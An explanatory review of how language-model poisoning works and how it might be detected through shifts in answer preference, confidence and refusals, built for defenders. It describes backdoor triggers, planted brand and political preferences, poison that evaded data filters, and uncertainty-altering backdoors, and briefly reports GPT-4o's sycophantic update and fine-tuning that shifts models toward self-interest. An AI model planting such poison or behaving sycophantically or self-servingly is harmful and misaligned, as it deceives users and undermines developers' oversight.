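# Behavioural signs of a poisoned language model: changes in response priorities, uncertainty and safety filtering

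## What is a poisoned model, and what could its behaviour give away?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can change the program. Poisoning is deliberate tampering with a model's training data or training process to change how the model behaves. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that produced signatures for recognising computer worms.

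A poisoned model can score as well as before on mathematics and reading tests while recommending a different product, stating a false claim with more certainty, or answering a request it used to decline. These are changes in response prioritisation, uncertainty and safety filtering, respectively. All three can be measured, but it is unclear whether they appear early enough, and are distinctive enough, to reveal the tampering.

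### How a model is built, and where poison can enter

A model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start out random. Pre-training adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which completes text but does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Developers gather much of the text from the web, so an attacker with no access to the developer can plant lasting behaviour by placing content online, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that malicious edits could affect 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia in the copies used for training.

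The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. These include examples of how to decline harmful requests, so poison at this stage acts directly on safety behaviour. The stage's exposure depends on whose data is used. Zhang and colleagues regard it as the harder target, because companies often check their private fine-tuning data by hand. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that many organisations take instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities, and have trouble vetting it.

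The next stage is preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would pick, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and learns from the comparisons directly. Both methods rely on human judgements, often from many people, some of whom may be dishonest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) argues that a user who can only write prompts and upvote or downvote answers can change the model for everyone else.

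Developers then repeat much of this on models already in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new post-training (all training after pre-training). ChatGPT also learns from users' conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can update its model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by its engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that turns user interactions into reward signals, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

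Periodic retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to poison a model. In the real incidents that NIST lists, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, attackers created the poisoned data after the system's release and relied on the system to keep learning. But retraining also helps the defender, who can use the last trusted version as a reference model and check whether each new version behaves like it.

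*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains on tampered examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Anyone who builds on a model downloaded from a stranger risks model poisoning.

Researchers usually measure the amount of poison by the poison share, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. This measure is imperfect because, as *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) notes, the amount of poison an attacker needs may stay fixed as the model and its clean data grow.

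### Poison that always acts, and poison that waits

Surveys sort poisoning attacks by their goal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists untargeted attacks, which degrade a system's overall performance; targeted attacks on chosen inputs; and backdoors. Untargeted attacks are the easiest of these to detect because, as NIST observes, they do so much damage that ordinary performance figures usually reveal them.

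For anyone watching a model's behaviour, it matters more whether the planted behaviour needs a trigger, meaning a word, phrase or context that switches it on. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues call one form of this belief manipulation and give the example of a model that recommends HP printers over Epson printers to every user who asks.

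Only triggerless poisoning necessarily changes how a model responds to ordinary prompts. A backdoored model might behave slightly oddly without its trigger, but it does not have to, and an attacker would prefer that it did not. Normal behaviour on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor.

Even triggerless poison shows only on the subjects it affects, so a thousand test questions about chemistry will not reveal a bias about printers. The distinction between triggered and triggerless poison is also blurred, because a trigger need not be a strange string of characters. Fendley and colleagues include concepts and sentence styles as triggers. If the trigger is a common subject such as politics, ordinary users will set it off often, and so will a tester whose prompts cover politics.

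### Three signals and the numbers they yield

Response prioritisation is which of several competing answers, options or considerations a model ranks first, and by what margin. The margin comes from log-probabilities. A model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the log-probability is the logarithm of that number. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how compression changes a model's decisions, defines the margin as the log-probability of the top option minus that of the best alternative:

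margin = log p(A) − log p(B)

Suppose the reference model gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.30. The margin is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. A retrained version gives them 0.48 and 0.42, so the margin drops to 0.13, but the answer is still A. An observer tracking this change has to compare the same two options in the same order across versions, so that a negative margin means the ranking has reversed.

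The same subtraction works for whole sentences. Zhang and colleagues compare the probability of a response that favours the planted option with the probability of one that favours its rival, and count the attack as successful if the first is higher. This yes-or-no result is enough to judge an attack, but it doesn't show the gradual changes in the margin that an early warning would need.

Different measures of a model's uncertainty can give conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes token confidence, the probability a model assigns to an answer, from confidence that the model states in words or numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses four measures: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers to the same question, a stated percentage such as "73%", and hedging words. According to *Same Answer, Different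 Confidence*, earlier comparisons reached different conclusions about which measure is the most trustworthy. A monitor should therefore use one measure consistently.

Confidence is also distinct from calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers given with 80 percent confidence, a well-calibrated model gets about 80 percent right. An evaluator needs questions with known answers to measure calibration, but can track confidence on any question.

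Margin and token confidence are calculated from the same probabilities, so they are not independent evidence, but one can change while the other stays the same. For example, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 for the top two answers give the same margin as 0.40 and 0.20, but token confidence is much lower in the second case because more of the probability has gone to other answers.

Safety filtering covers two mechanisms that a user may be unable to tell apart. The first is the model's own refusals, which it learned in training. The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that the model declines. The second is a safety filter, a separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes such filters as wrappers around the main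 model.

A safety filter gives a harmfulness score as well as a decision to block or allow. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the simple version blocks any request that scores 0.50 or more. A tiered version blocks requests that score 0.90 or more and allows those below 0.30. For requests in between, it generates an answer and scores the answer instead. Lowering a threshold stops more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. Because the score is continuous, the average score of a model's answers could rise from 0.20 to 0.35 without changing what a filter set at 0.50 blocks.

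Published figures often add the two mechanisms together. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter could be responsible for almost none or almost all of the refusals credited to it, in settings that a results table would describe identically. Separating the two is essential when studying poisoning, because poison in the language model leaves a separate filter untouched. Such poisoning can change the model's refusal rate and the filter's scores on the model's answers, but not the filter's scores on a fixed list of requests. If those request scores change, somebody has updated or poisoned the filter.

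### Why accuracy can stay level while all three move

The simplest reason is that newly wrong and newly right answers can cancel out in an accuracy score. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and retraining makes 30 of those answers wrong and 30 others right, its accuracy stays at 80 percent although 60 answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a study of compressed models, calls such changes flips. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 public comparisons between a model and its compressed version. Accuracy was exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two versions still differed in which questions they got right. Nobody had poisoned these models, so the figures show how much change an accuracy score can hide, but not how much it hides when a model has been poisoned.

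Accuracy also depends only on the top answer. The fall from 0.69 to 0.13 in the example above doesn't change the score, but it makes the answer easier to overturn. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which examines how the software that runs a model can alter its output, found that flips concentrate on answers with a small margin, though the length of the output predicted them almost as well.

Tests can also miss poisoning because they don't measure the affected behaviour. An accuracy test cannot score a printer recommendation, which has no correct answer, and a mathematics benchmark does not record refusals. Attackers also want ordinary performance to stay intact. Zhao and colleagues note that large networks make this possible because they can memorise a few poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse at other tasks.

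Evaluations can miss a change in a model's behaviour even when the change is unintended. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, prone to flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

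That episode also shows that a change in behaviour alone doesn't prove poisoning, because it involved no attack. Ordinary training changes preferences, confidence and refusals too. To attribute a change to poison, an experimenter must compare the model with a matched control given the same amount and kind of training on clean data, so that only the poison differs.

### What different observers can measure

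*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (partial access to internals, including log-probabilities) and white-box (everything, including weights). Each level includes the access provided by the one before it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, which give more information than text alone.

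| Observer sees | Response prioritisation | Uncertainty | Safety filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often each option wins over repeated runs | Stated percentages, hedging words, agreement between runs | Refusals and blocks, sometimes hard to tell apart |
| Text and log-probabilities | The margin itself | The probability of the answer as well | As above, plus the probability that an answer opens with a refusal |
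| Weights | The margin for any wording, without query limits | As above, plus internal readings | The model's refusals with no filter in the way |

Internal readings are measurements of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Filter scores don't fit neatly into these levels of access, because access to a model's weights doesn't include the separate classifier that a company runs in front of it. Charnock and colleagues list access to the filter's responses as a separate permission.

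An observer who sees only text can still partly recover a model's output probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates them by giving the model the same context many times and counting how often each continuation appears. With 100 runs, the estimate for an option whose true probability is one half has a standard error of five percentage points, and an option with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 90% chance of never appearing. Gradual changes in the probabilities of unlikely answers are therefore almost undetectable from text alone. The observer also needs saved answers from the old version, or continued access to it, for comparison.

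### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A detector combines its measurements into one suspicion score per model and flags every model that scores above a threshold. Flagging a clean model is a false alarm, and passing a poisoned one is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if four poisoned models score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the poisoned model scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A threshold of 0.55 here gives no false alarms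 and one miss, while a threshold of 0.25 gives no misses but flags half the clean models.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including useless ones, and doesn't account for how rare poisoning is. If one update in a thousand is poisoned, a detector that catches every poisoned update but has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent will raise about 50 false alarms for each true one. A developer that released a new version every five hours, the fastest pace Jackson and colleagues describe, would release about 1,750 versions a year and investigate a clean one roughly every four days.

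## Does poisoning change which answer a model puts first?

An update can shrink a model's margin without changing its top answer. In the earlier example, where the margin fell from 0.69 to 0.13, the model favoured option A over option B by 2 to 1 before the update and by 8 to 7 afterwards.

Anyone who can read log-probabilities can measure this change by asking each version the question once. An observer who sees only text must estimate it from how often the model chooses A, which falls from 67 percent of the answers that name either option before the update to 53 percent after it. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, this observer needs about 210 such answers from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

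Most answers are longer than one token, and an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each calculated given the question and the tokens before it. These log-probabilities are almost always negative, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one regardless of content. The margin between "Paris" and a ten-word alternative in one version of the model therefore means little. Most of this length effect cancels out when a tester compares the same two answers across versions.

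The margin between two answers can reverse while a benchmark score improves. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports training two models by direct preference optimisation with 10 percent of the data poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer took a negative stance towards AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that stance. After training, both models gave the negative answer the higher log-probability on nearly all the poisoned pairs, while one of them, a Qwen model, gained 18.3 percentage points on a helpfulness benchmark. Because those pairs came from the training data, the margins show that the models learned the planted preference, but not how far it spread to other prompts. The negative stance also became more common in answers to new prompts.

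### True facts replaced by false ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tracked the margin between true and false answers while a model learned from poisoned text. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and continued pre-training them on statements about 52 facts. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The statements imitated encyclopaedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic writing. The poison share, meaning the share of statements that gave the false answer, was 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent.

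Training ran for about 12,000 steps, and the researchers saved copies of each model along the way. They calculated the margin for every fact and sorted the models' written answers into correct, poisoned (matching the false answer) and ambiguous (matching neither).

| Poison share | Poisoned answers, all four model sizes | Mean margin at the end of training, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
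| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Above 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Above 55%, with a peak of about 64% across the two highest shares | −7.3 |

The margins in the table compare the first token of each answer, true minus false, so a negative margin means the false answer leads. The paper's abstract reports over 55 percent for all shares from 50 percent up, but the detailed results reach that level only at shares of 90 percent and above.

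The share of ambiguous answers stayed between about 25 and 35 percent at every poisoning level, falling slightly at the highest levels. The poison mostly turned right answers into wrong ones rather than ambiguous ones, so a tester who counted only vague or evasive answers would have noticed very little.

The average margin can also hide reversals on individual questions. At a poison share of 10 percent, the 3B model's mean margin was strongly positive, yet 8 percent of its answers were the planted falsehoods. The mean was still high because the margins for most facts had not moved. Some of that 8 percent may be ordinary error, because small models get some general-knowledge questions wrong even without poison. Even so, a monitor should check the margin for each question separately and count how many have reversed compared with the reference model.

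The share of facts on which a model preferred the false answer stayed level for long stretches of training and then jumped, at both low and high proportions of poisoned data. With 100 percent poison, the jump came after about 1,000 steps. Someone who monitors a model by counting wrong answers could therefore miss a series of lightly poisoned updates until most of the harm had happened.

The margin might give earlier warning, since a count of reversals doesn't change until the margin crosses zero. Results at the 50 percent share hint at this, as the 3B model's mean margin fell from about −0.6 halfway through training to −1.5 at the end. But Churina and colleagues report the mean at only three points in each run, too few to tell whether it falls steadily during a plateau or drops suddenly when the answers change.

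Poisoning changed answers about common, concrete facts the most, while answers about specialised or time-specific facts were more stable. Largely the same questions were the most and least reliable across model sizes and shares of poisoned data. A test built only from obscure questions could therefore underestimate the damage.

The main limit on these results is that the training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. A poison share of 10 percent therefore means that a tenth of what the model read about those facts was false. In a real update, with millions of documents on other subjects, the same false statements would be a tiny share of the whole. But an obscure fact may appear in so few documents that an attacker can supply nearly all of them. The balance of true and false statements about that fact would then resemble the 90 or 100 percent condition, although the model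 would also read a lot of unrelated text.

Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also fell sharply in the poisoned models, but much less after the same amount of training on unpoisoned text. A developer who ran the test would have known that something had gone wrong. Late in training, some models responded to requests for an explanation with repetitive loops. Churina and colleagues nevertheless describe the poisoning as leaving overall performance intact, and scores on two tests of truthfulness and alignment did stay mostly stable.

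### Brands, people and viewpoints

An accuracy test will detect a reversed fact if the test includes that fact. To detect changed preferences between brands, people or viewpoints, researchers instead count how often the model mentions or chooses each one.

In early work the change was obvious. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to make a model mention one of six names, among them Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative light. It added poisoned examples to two preference datasets, equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original data. The model was then trained for three rounds on those of its own answers that a poisoned reward model ranked highest. In 18 of the 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset, the planted mentions became more common with each round and reached at least 10 percent of test prompts. In 10 of the 12 positive combinations, they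 reached at least 95 percent.

A tester could have noticed this without asking any special question, because the names appeared in answers to unrelated prompts. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at or below about 3 percent. All these figures describe the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest among several, so a user who received a single answer would probably have seen fewer mentions.

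On ordinary test pairs from one of the datasets, the clean and poisoned reward models both picked the better answer 71.8 percent of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues then paired answers containing the planted mention with the answers that people had originally preferred. The clean model chose the planted answer in 22 percent of these pairs, and the poisoned models chose it in 88 percent.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger on 22 models in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark first released in 2024. They poisoned 3 percent of the preference pairs to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Compared with the same models trained on clean data, the average mention rate with the trigger rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model, Yi-1.5-9B, and by 82 points in the most vulnerable, Qwen-1.5-14B. Without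 the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of their clean versions, but Llama-2-13B's rate of mentioning Starbucks differed by 16 points.

To see the planted behaviour, a tester would have had to end prompts with the right everyday question and then notice the extra mentions. Testers would have been less likely to discover other triggers, such as the out-of-place word "SUDO", which few would think to type. In Llama-3-8B, "SUDO" raised mentions of Tesla by 97 points, compared with about 6 points for the everyday question. The mention rate also grew with the share of poisoned data, roughly exponentially according to the equations Fu and colleagues fitted, so most of the visible change came at the higher shares.

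In both of these studies the training data contained the names that the attacker wanted to promote, so a careful search might have found them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted preferences through data that barely referred to the target. A model instructed to favour a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, wrote the training answers, and the researchers discarded every answer in which a word search or a language-model judge found a sign of the target. The remaining answers looked like short, harmless replies to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. Models trained on these replies still acquired the preference, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the replies.

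The researchers measured this with 50 variants of a request to name a favourite religion, president, leader or country, depending on the target. Models trained on comparable clean data almost never named the target. The table shows the share of requests for which GPT-4.1 named the target after training on poisoned data.

| Target | No targeted filtering | After an informed judge removed suspicious examples | After another model paraphrased every answer |
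|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Even with a full description of the attack and its target, the judge flagged no more than 6 percent of the examples. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), the same researchers say they don't know what the poison consists of. Testing the trained model becomes much more important if even the poison's creators cannot find it in the data.

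These strong effects came from training data in which every example was poisoned. In smaller experiments that mixed poisoned and clean examples, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000. A commenter on the post suggested that clean examples counteract a preference that applies all the time but don't weaken the response to a rare trigger, because they never contain the trigger.

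Asking the pro-Reagan model directly about its favourite things exposed its preference. A judge model reported that something was off in 100 percent of evaluations of its answers, but also in 30 percent of evaluations of the clean model, so the question worked better for comparing versions than for testing one model alone. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another at length, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores.

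Draganov and colleagues also tried to plant preferences for 30 public figures in three sizes of Gemma 3, and the results varied widely by figure. In the largest model, the share of questions answered with the target's name rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong, 48 for Nelson Mandela and 46 for Marie Curie. For George Orwell, Angela Merkel, Pablo Picasso and two others, the share did not change in any of the models.

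This test reveals only the model's top choice, because it asks the model to name the greatest person. Orwell could therefore have climbed from twentieth place to third and the result would still be zero. The researchers also asked direct questions of the form "Who do you find more admirable: X or Y?", but they used them to measure how popular each figure was to begin with. Repeating those questions after training would have shown movement further down the ranking.

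Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used this more sensitive kind of comparison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pre-trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing traces of poison favouring one of two rivals: Citroen or Renault, Boeing or Airbus, Pfizer or Moderna. They then took new passages praising the promoted brand, made copies with the two names swapped, and recorded which version the model assigned a higher probability. Because both versions contain both names, a name's general popularity largely cancels out.

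The clean 1.3B base model favoured the promoted brand 52.5 percent of the time. This rose to between 64 and 72 percent when poison made up between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of the training tokens. After instruction tuning on clean data, it fell back to about 54 percent, compared with 51 percent for a clean model tuned the same way. Clean models of other sizes scored as high as 56.5 percent after tuning, so nobody could have identified poisoning from a score of 54 percent without a matched control. A developer can get a much clearer signal by testing the base model, before instruction tuning masks the preference.

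### Building a panel of forced choices

These experiments suggest testing models with a forced-choice panel, a fixed set of two-option questions that a tester puts to the reference model and to every new version. The panel gives a margin for each pair of options. The pairs should cover subjects that an attacker might want to influence, such as rival products, public figures and disputed policies. They can also set one consideration against another, such as a user's interests against the model's own continued operation. Harmful fine-tuning can shift that choice towards self-interest.

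The tester should ask every question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Suppose the margin for A over B is 0.9 with A listed first and −0.3 with B listed first. If both options gain equally from going first, the preference for A is the average, 0.3, and the advantage of going first is half the difference, 0.6. If the tester used only one order, an update that changed only the effect of position would look like a change in preference. Using a new random order for each version of the model would create the same confusion. If the panel has too many options to try every order, the tester should therefore make one set of shuffled lists and give it to every version.

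Each question also needs several wordings, because a planted answer may appear in some and not in others. Churina and colleagues used ten formats, including direct questions, sentences to complete, true-or-false statements and requests for a single word. One of their poisoned models called a hockey puck a ball in response to a direct question and a true-or-false statement. When asked for a yes or no, or for an answer in a strict data format, the model often broke the format instead. The researchers also asked in Russian about facts poisoned in English. The models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their errors were ambiguous than matched the planted answer.

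Changing the dialect of a prompt can change how toxic a poisoned model's reply is. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, poisoned Llama models with prompts in African American English paired with toxic replies. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the 3B model's toxicity score was 35.1 for prompts in that dialect and 4.5 for the same prompts in standard American English. The results were erratic, and with a larger dataset that was 1.31 percent poisoned, the two scores were only 2.4 and 1.8. But a tester who wrote every paraphrase in standard English would have missed most of the effect where it was strongest.

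Averaging over wordings and orders also reduces noise. Suppose each question has five wordings in two orders, and each prompt's margin varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.5 for reasons unrelated to preference. If the ten prompts vary independently, their average has a standard error of about 0.16, so the fall of 0.56 in the opening example is 3.5 standard errors. In a panel of 200 pairs, chance alone would produce a shift that large in at least one pair about 8 percent of the time. But the margins for paraphrases of the same question tend to be correlated, so the true standard error will be larger.

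Ordinary updates also change preferences, and more averaging does not remove those changes, so the tester has to set the alarm threshold by running the panel on updates known to be clean. A developer who runs the panel at every release also needs sequential tests to stop false alarms from accumulating. The 10 percent condition in *Layer of Truth* shows that the alarm should respond to a large shift in a few pairs as well as to a small shift in the average.

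A panel's biggest weakness is that it covers only the subjects in its questions, and the number of pairs to compare grows quickly as subjects are added. Thirty public figures make 435 pairs, and 1,000 brands make 499,500. Comparing each brand with only ten rivals reduces this to 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 prompts using one wording in both orders, but it still misses any brand the tester did not think to list. Open requests, such as asking for a good printer, need no list of rivals, but they reveal only the top choice, and the tester still has to think of printers. Publishing the whole panel would make the gaps in its coverage easier to exploit, because an attacker could choose a subject it leaves out.

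## Does poisoning change how certain a model is?

A margin compares only two answers, so it doesn't show how the model spreads the rest of its probability or whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies. Poisoning can change both without changing the top answer.

### Measures of uncertainty

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

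Entropy is a sum over all the options. Suppose a question has six options, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to one of them and 0.02 to each of the others. The entropy is 0.49 in natural logarithms. If the model instead gives 0.20 to the same option and 0.16 to each of the others, the top answer is the same, but the entropy is 1.79, almost the maximum for six options.

Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of plausible answers. The tester chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, such as 90 percent of the time. Using a batch of questions with known answers, the tester then finds a cutoff such that the model's probability for the right answer is above it about that often. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option above the cutoff, and a larger set means more uncertainty. With a cutoff of 0.15, the two distributions above give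 sets of one and six options.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns calibration into a single number. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

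The remaining two measures use only the model's written output. They are its stated confidence and its "I don't know" rate, the share of its answers to a fixed set of questions that amount to "I don't know".

| Measure | What the tester must see | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the options | Log-probabilities | No |
| Size of the conformal prediction set | Log-probabilities | Yes, to set the cutoff |
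| ECE and Brier score | Log-probabilities or stated confidence | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Text | No |
| Rate of "I don't know" | Text | No |

### How calibration can worsen while accuracy stays level

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, which are split by confidence into two groups of 500. In the high-confidence group, its accuracy is 0.88 and its mean confidence is 0.90. In the low-confidence group, its accuracy is 0.61 and its mean confidence is 0.60. After an update, the model gives the same answers, but its mean confidence rises to 0.97 in the high-confidence group and 0.75 in the low-confidence group.

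Before: 0.5 × |0.88 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.61 − 0.60| = 0.015

After: 0.5 × |0.88 − 0.97| + 0.5 × |0.61 − 0.75| = 0.115

Accuracy is 74.5 percent both times, and the Brier score changes much less than ECE. If every answer has its group's mean confidence, the Brier score rises only from 0.172 to 0.186, because most of it comes from the model's error rate, which hasn't changed.

ECE is never negative, so random error raises it. With 500 answers in each group, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.015 by chance. The starting value in the example is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, but 0.115 is far too large to be due to chance. Using more groups with fewer answers in each would raise this chance level.

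Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that an automatic marker had rejected correct answers such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Fixing these errors raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet, and made both look much better calibrated. An update that only taught a model to answer with surnames could therefore appear to have worsened its calibration.

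### A backdoor that targets uncertainty

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that an attacker can change a model's uncertainty while trying to preserve its answers. They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". On questions with the trigger, they trained the models to give all six options nearly equal probability, with the original answer slightly ahead. On the other questions, they reinforced the models' original answers so that the models would seem normal without the trigger.

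This was model poisoning, because the researchers changed the training objective as well as the data. The result doesn't show that someone who could only add examples to another developer's dataset would have the same control over a model's uncertainty.

The table shows how often uncertainty rose when the researchers added the simplest trigger, a short string of text. They tested the models on a dataset they had not used for training, then with a step-by-step reasoning prompt, and then on biomedical questions.

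| Model | Success, standard prompt | Success, step-by-step prompt | Success, biomedical questions | Accuracy without and with the trigger, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.6%, 64.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 60.0%, 53.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 76.8% | 57.2% | 74.6%, 63.4% |
| Yi-34B | 97.2% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 73.8%, 76.8% |

These success rates give limited information because any rise in entropy, however small, counted as a success. A trigger that made only small random changes to the probabilities would raise entropy on about half the questions. Zeng and colleagues also calculated a success rate from the size of the conformal prediction set and reported the lower of the two rates, so 50 percent is not an exact baseline. Still, Mistral's 57.2 percent on biomedical questions could reflect a weak effect.

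The trigger also changed some answers. Mistral's accuracy fell by 11.2 points on the standard test, and Qwen2's fell by 14.8 points on the biomedical questions. Even where accuracy stayed level, the trigger could have changed which questions the model answered correctly.

The researchers tried three defences, all on Mistral. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100 percent. ONION, a tool that uses another language model to detect and delete out-of-place words, reduced it to 98 percent. Removing the 20 percent of the model's weights closest to zero reduced it to 76.8 percent.

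Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the originals. Similar accuracy does not rule out a change in uncertainty on ordinary questions, but the training aimed to prevent such a change, so a monitor that never used the trigger would have had little to detect.

### Whether poison raises or lowers confidence

Zeng and colleagues lowered confidence because they trained for it. An attacker who trains a model to produce one fixed piece of text tends to make it more confident. With 10,000 training examples, a poison share of 10 percent and three passes through the data, the planted text appears 3,000 times but each clean example appears only three times, so the model learns to reproduce the planted text with almost complete certainty.

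In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a detector around this effect. Their main version flags an answer if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. In ordinary text, such runs usually end sooner, at a point where several continuations are plausible. In tests with five kinds of trigger on three models, the detector caught nearly all the planted outputs with few false alarms in most settings. It needs only the probability of the top token at each step and can run while the model is writing.

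However, Wang and colleagues' method detects individual poisoned answers, not poisoned models, so it works only when the trigger is present. The attacks they tested also planted fixed text, such as a particular command. If a backdoor made a model praise a brand in varied language, the detector would have no repeated sequence to find.

When a backdoor plants false answers to many questions, its effect on confidence is less consistent. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested published models whose makers had trained them to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger (a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp) was present. The researchers asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct and converted the reply to a number between 0 and 1, which they call belief. They also calculated the average probability of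 the tokens in each reply.

| Model and trigger | Mean belief in false answers | AUROC for low belief | Token confidence, correct answers without the trigger | Token confidence, false answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, name | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B, time | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, greeting | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, time | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
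| Qwen2.5 72B, name | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, greeting | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

An AUROC above 0.5 here means that belief tended to be lower for false answers than for correct ones. In five of the six cases, confidence was lower for the planted falsehoods than for the correct answers. In the Qwen model with the name trigger, neither belief nor token confidence distinguished false answers from correct ones better than chance.

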